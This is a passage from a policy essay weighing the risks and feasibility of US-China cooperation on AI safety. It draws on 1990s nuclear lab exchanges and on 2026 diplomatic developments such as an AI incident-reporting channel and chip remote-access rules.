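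|---|---|---|
| Verification | Proving how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors might learn about sensitive hardware, or a partner might build in a way to cheat |
| Shared protocols | Standards for protecting weights; a common definition of an AI incident | Governments may bend the standards to suit themselves |
| Infrastructure | Chips or software for safety experiments | A partner could use them for something else |
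| Evaluations | Tests for dangerous capabilities | Techniques for drawing out a model's best performance can also improve it |

Bucknall and colleagues judge verification and protocols to be easier areas for cooperation. They did not try to estimate the benefits, so the safest topics are not necessarily the most useful. But standards for protecting model weights are directly relevant to onward spread, and engineers could agree on them without revealing how their companies' defenses work. The same ranking puts shared computing power among the riskier things to offer, which is a reason to add it only after easier projects have gone well.

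From 1994 to 1998, scientists from the American nuclear weapons laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia worked with Chinese nuclear institutes on guarding nuclear material and detecting weapons tests. Committees from the two governments approved every topic in advance, and the Americans checked the backgrounds of Chinese visitors. The program had funding for only about two full-time staff, but it produced a model storage site in Beijing, with cameras, encrypted locks and bar codes for all the material. The Chinese turned down a joint experiment on earth tremors because the data might have revealed the power of their past tests.

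In 1999 a congressional committee led by Representative Christopher Cox alleged that China had used such exchanges to steal weapons secrets. The program ended, though scholars have since disputed many of the committee's claims. Domestic politics can therefore end small projects with careful rules even when they work technically.

A parallel exchange with Russia lasted until 2005 and went further, because the scientists involved already knew each other. They built a device that gave a yes-or-no answer to an agreed question, such as whether a container held weapons-grade plutonium, without showing what else was inside. No treaty ever used it. A similar check for AI might confirm that a training run had stayed below an agreed size without revealing how the model was trained, but nobody yet has a version that could withstand determined tampering.

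A 2025 historical study of these nuclear exchanges, satellite communications and encryption standards advises governments to start with modest projects, build ties between laboratories early, work on models behind the frontier, and concentrate on misuse by terrorists and criminals. The study counted an exchange as successful if it achieved its stated goals without giving away other secrets, and did not look closely at long-term effects. It therefore offers only thin evidence that such projects reduce danger, though better evidence that rivals can run them. Its advice is well suited to stopping expertise from spreading further, since criminals are more likely to get hold of a published older model than a closely guarded new one.

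### Whether the offer would strengthen China

This objection rules out the joint laboratory as a way of preventing onward spread, because the plan deliberately gives China an equal share of the best AI. It also counts against offering chips. Siegfried Hecker, the former director of Los Alamos, considered exchanges with China's nuclear scientists riskier than those with Russia's, because China's weapons program was less advanced and could gain more from them.

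The objection is much weaker against work on verification or the protection of model weights. Learning to guard its weights doesn't help a Chinese company build a better model, and the United States is safer if thieves can't steal them. Americans can also learn from such contact. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026) reports that former American officials saw the safety talks as a source of insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Those were government talks, but engineers working side by side would probably learn more.

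### Whether it would reward threats to leak

If governments pay laboratories to hold back dangerous models, a company could announce that it was about to publish one and wait for an offer. Forethought's plan includes similar threats. It lists building rival AI and threatening to sell the weights to China among the ways other countries might push the United States into an international project, and adds that such threats might not need to be very credible.

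The best protection is to reward laboratories for meeting a standard, at a rate fixed in advance. A laboratory with an excellent record should get as many chips as one that everybody fears, and a laboratory that makes threats should lose its place. This only partly answers the objection, because a program that treats everyone equally will spend much of its money on companies that were never going to cause trouble. Seeking out the greatest danger instead gives people a reason to look dangerous. The ISTC had this second problem because it relied on governments to certify how dangerous their scientists were, and those governments wanted the grants.

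Most Chinese companies would not need to bluff, because they already publish their model weights for commercial reasons. Paying them to stop would compensate them for lost business, which is less objectionable than paying blackmail but could require far more than 1,000 chips.

### Whether either government would agree

The 2026 talks between the US and China suggest that both governments might agree to limited cooperation on AI. They held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024 (Bucknall and colleagues). In September 2026 they held their first AI dialogue within trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other of AI incidents. The negotiators kept controls on chip exports out of the discussion (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026).

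Beijing accepted within a week, during President Xi's state visit to Washington. The two governments announced a channel for reporting incidents and planned another round of talks for November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that, according to the White House, both leaders would use President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". However, the Chinese announcement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), used "AI" throughout.

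In November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump had been reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Bessent told CNBC that when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither this agreement nor the expected exchange covers the movement of researchers or the publication of weights.

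Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, however, Washington restricted remote access to advanced American chips. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that overseas data centers serving Chinese companies must now identify their users. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Bessent's department therefore helped restrict access to American chips while he was negotiating with Beijing over AI safety. A program that lent chips to Chinese researchers would need an exception, which the Treasury is unlikely to want.

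China may not be eager to accept such an offer either. Bessent said China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best it can buy with a license, because it was trying to build its own (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Beijing's travel controls on AI researchers suggest it would also be reluctant to let them take American salaries.

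Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. One joint project that both could accept is having engineers from the two countries write the common definition of an AI incident that Bucknall and colleagues suggest. The new channel will be of little use if one government thinks a theft of model weights is worth reporting and the other doesn't.
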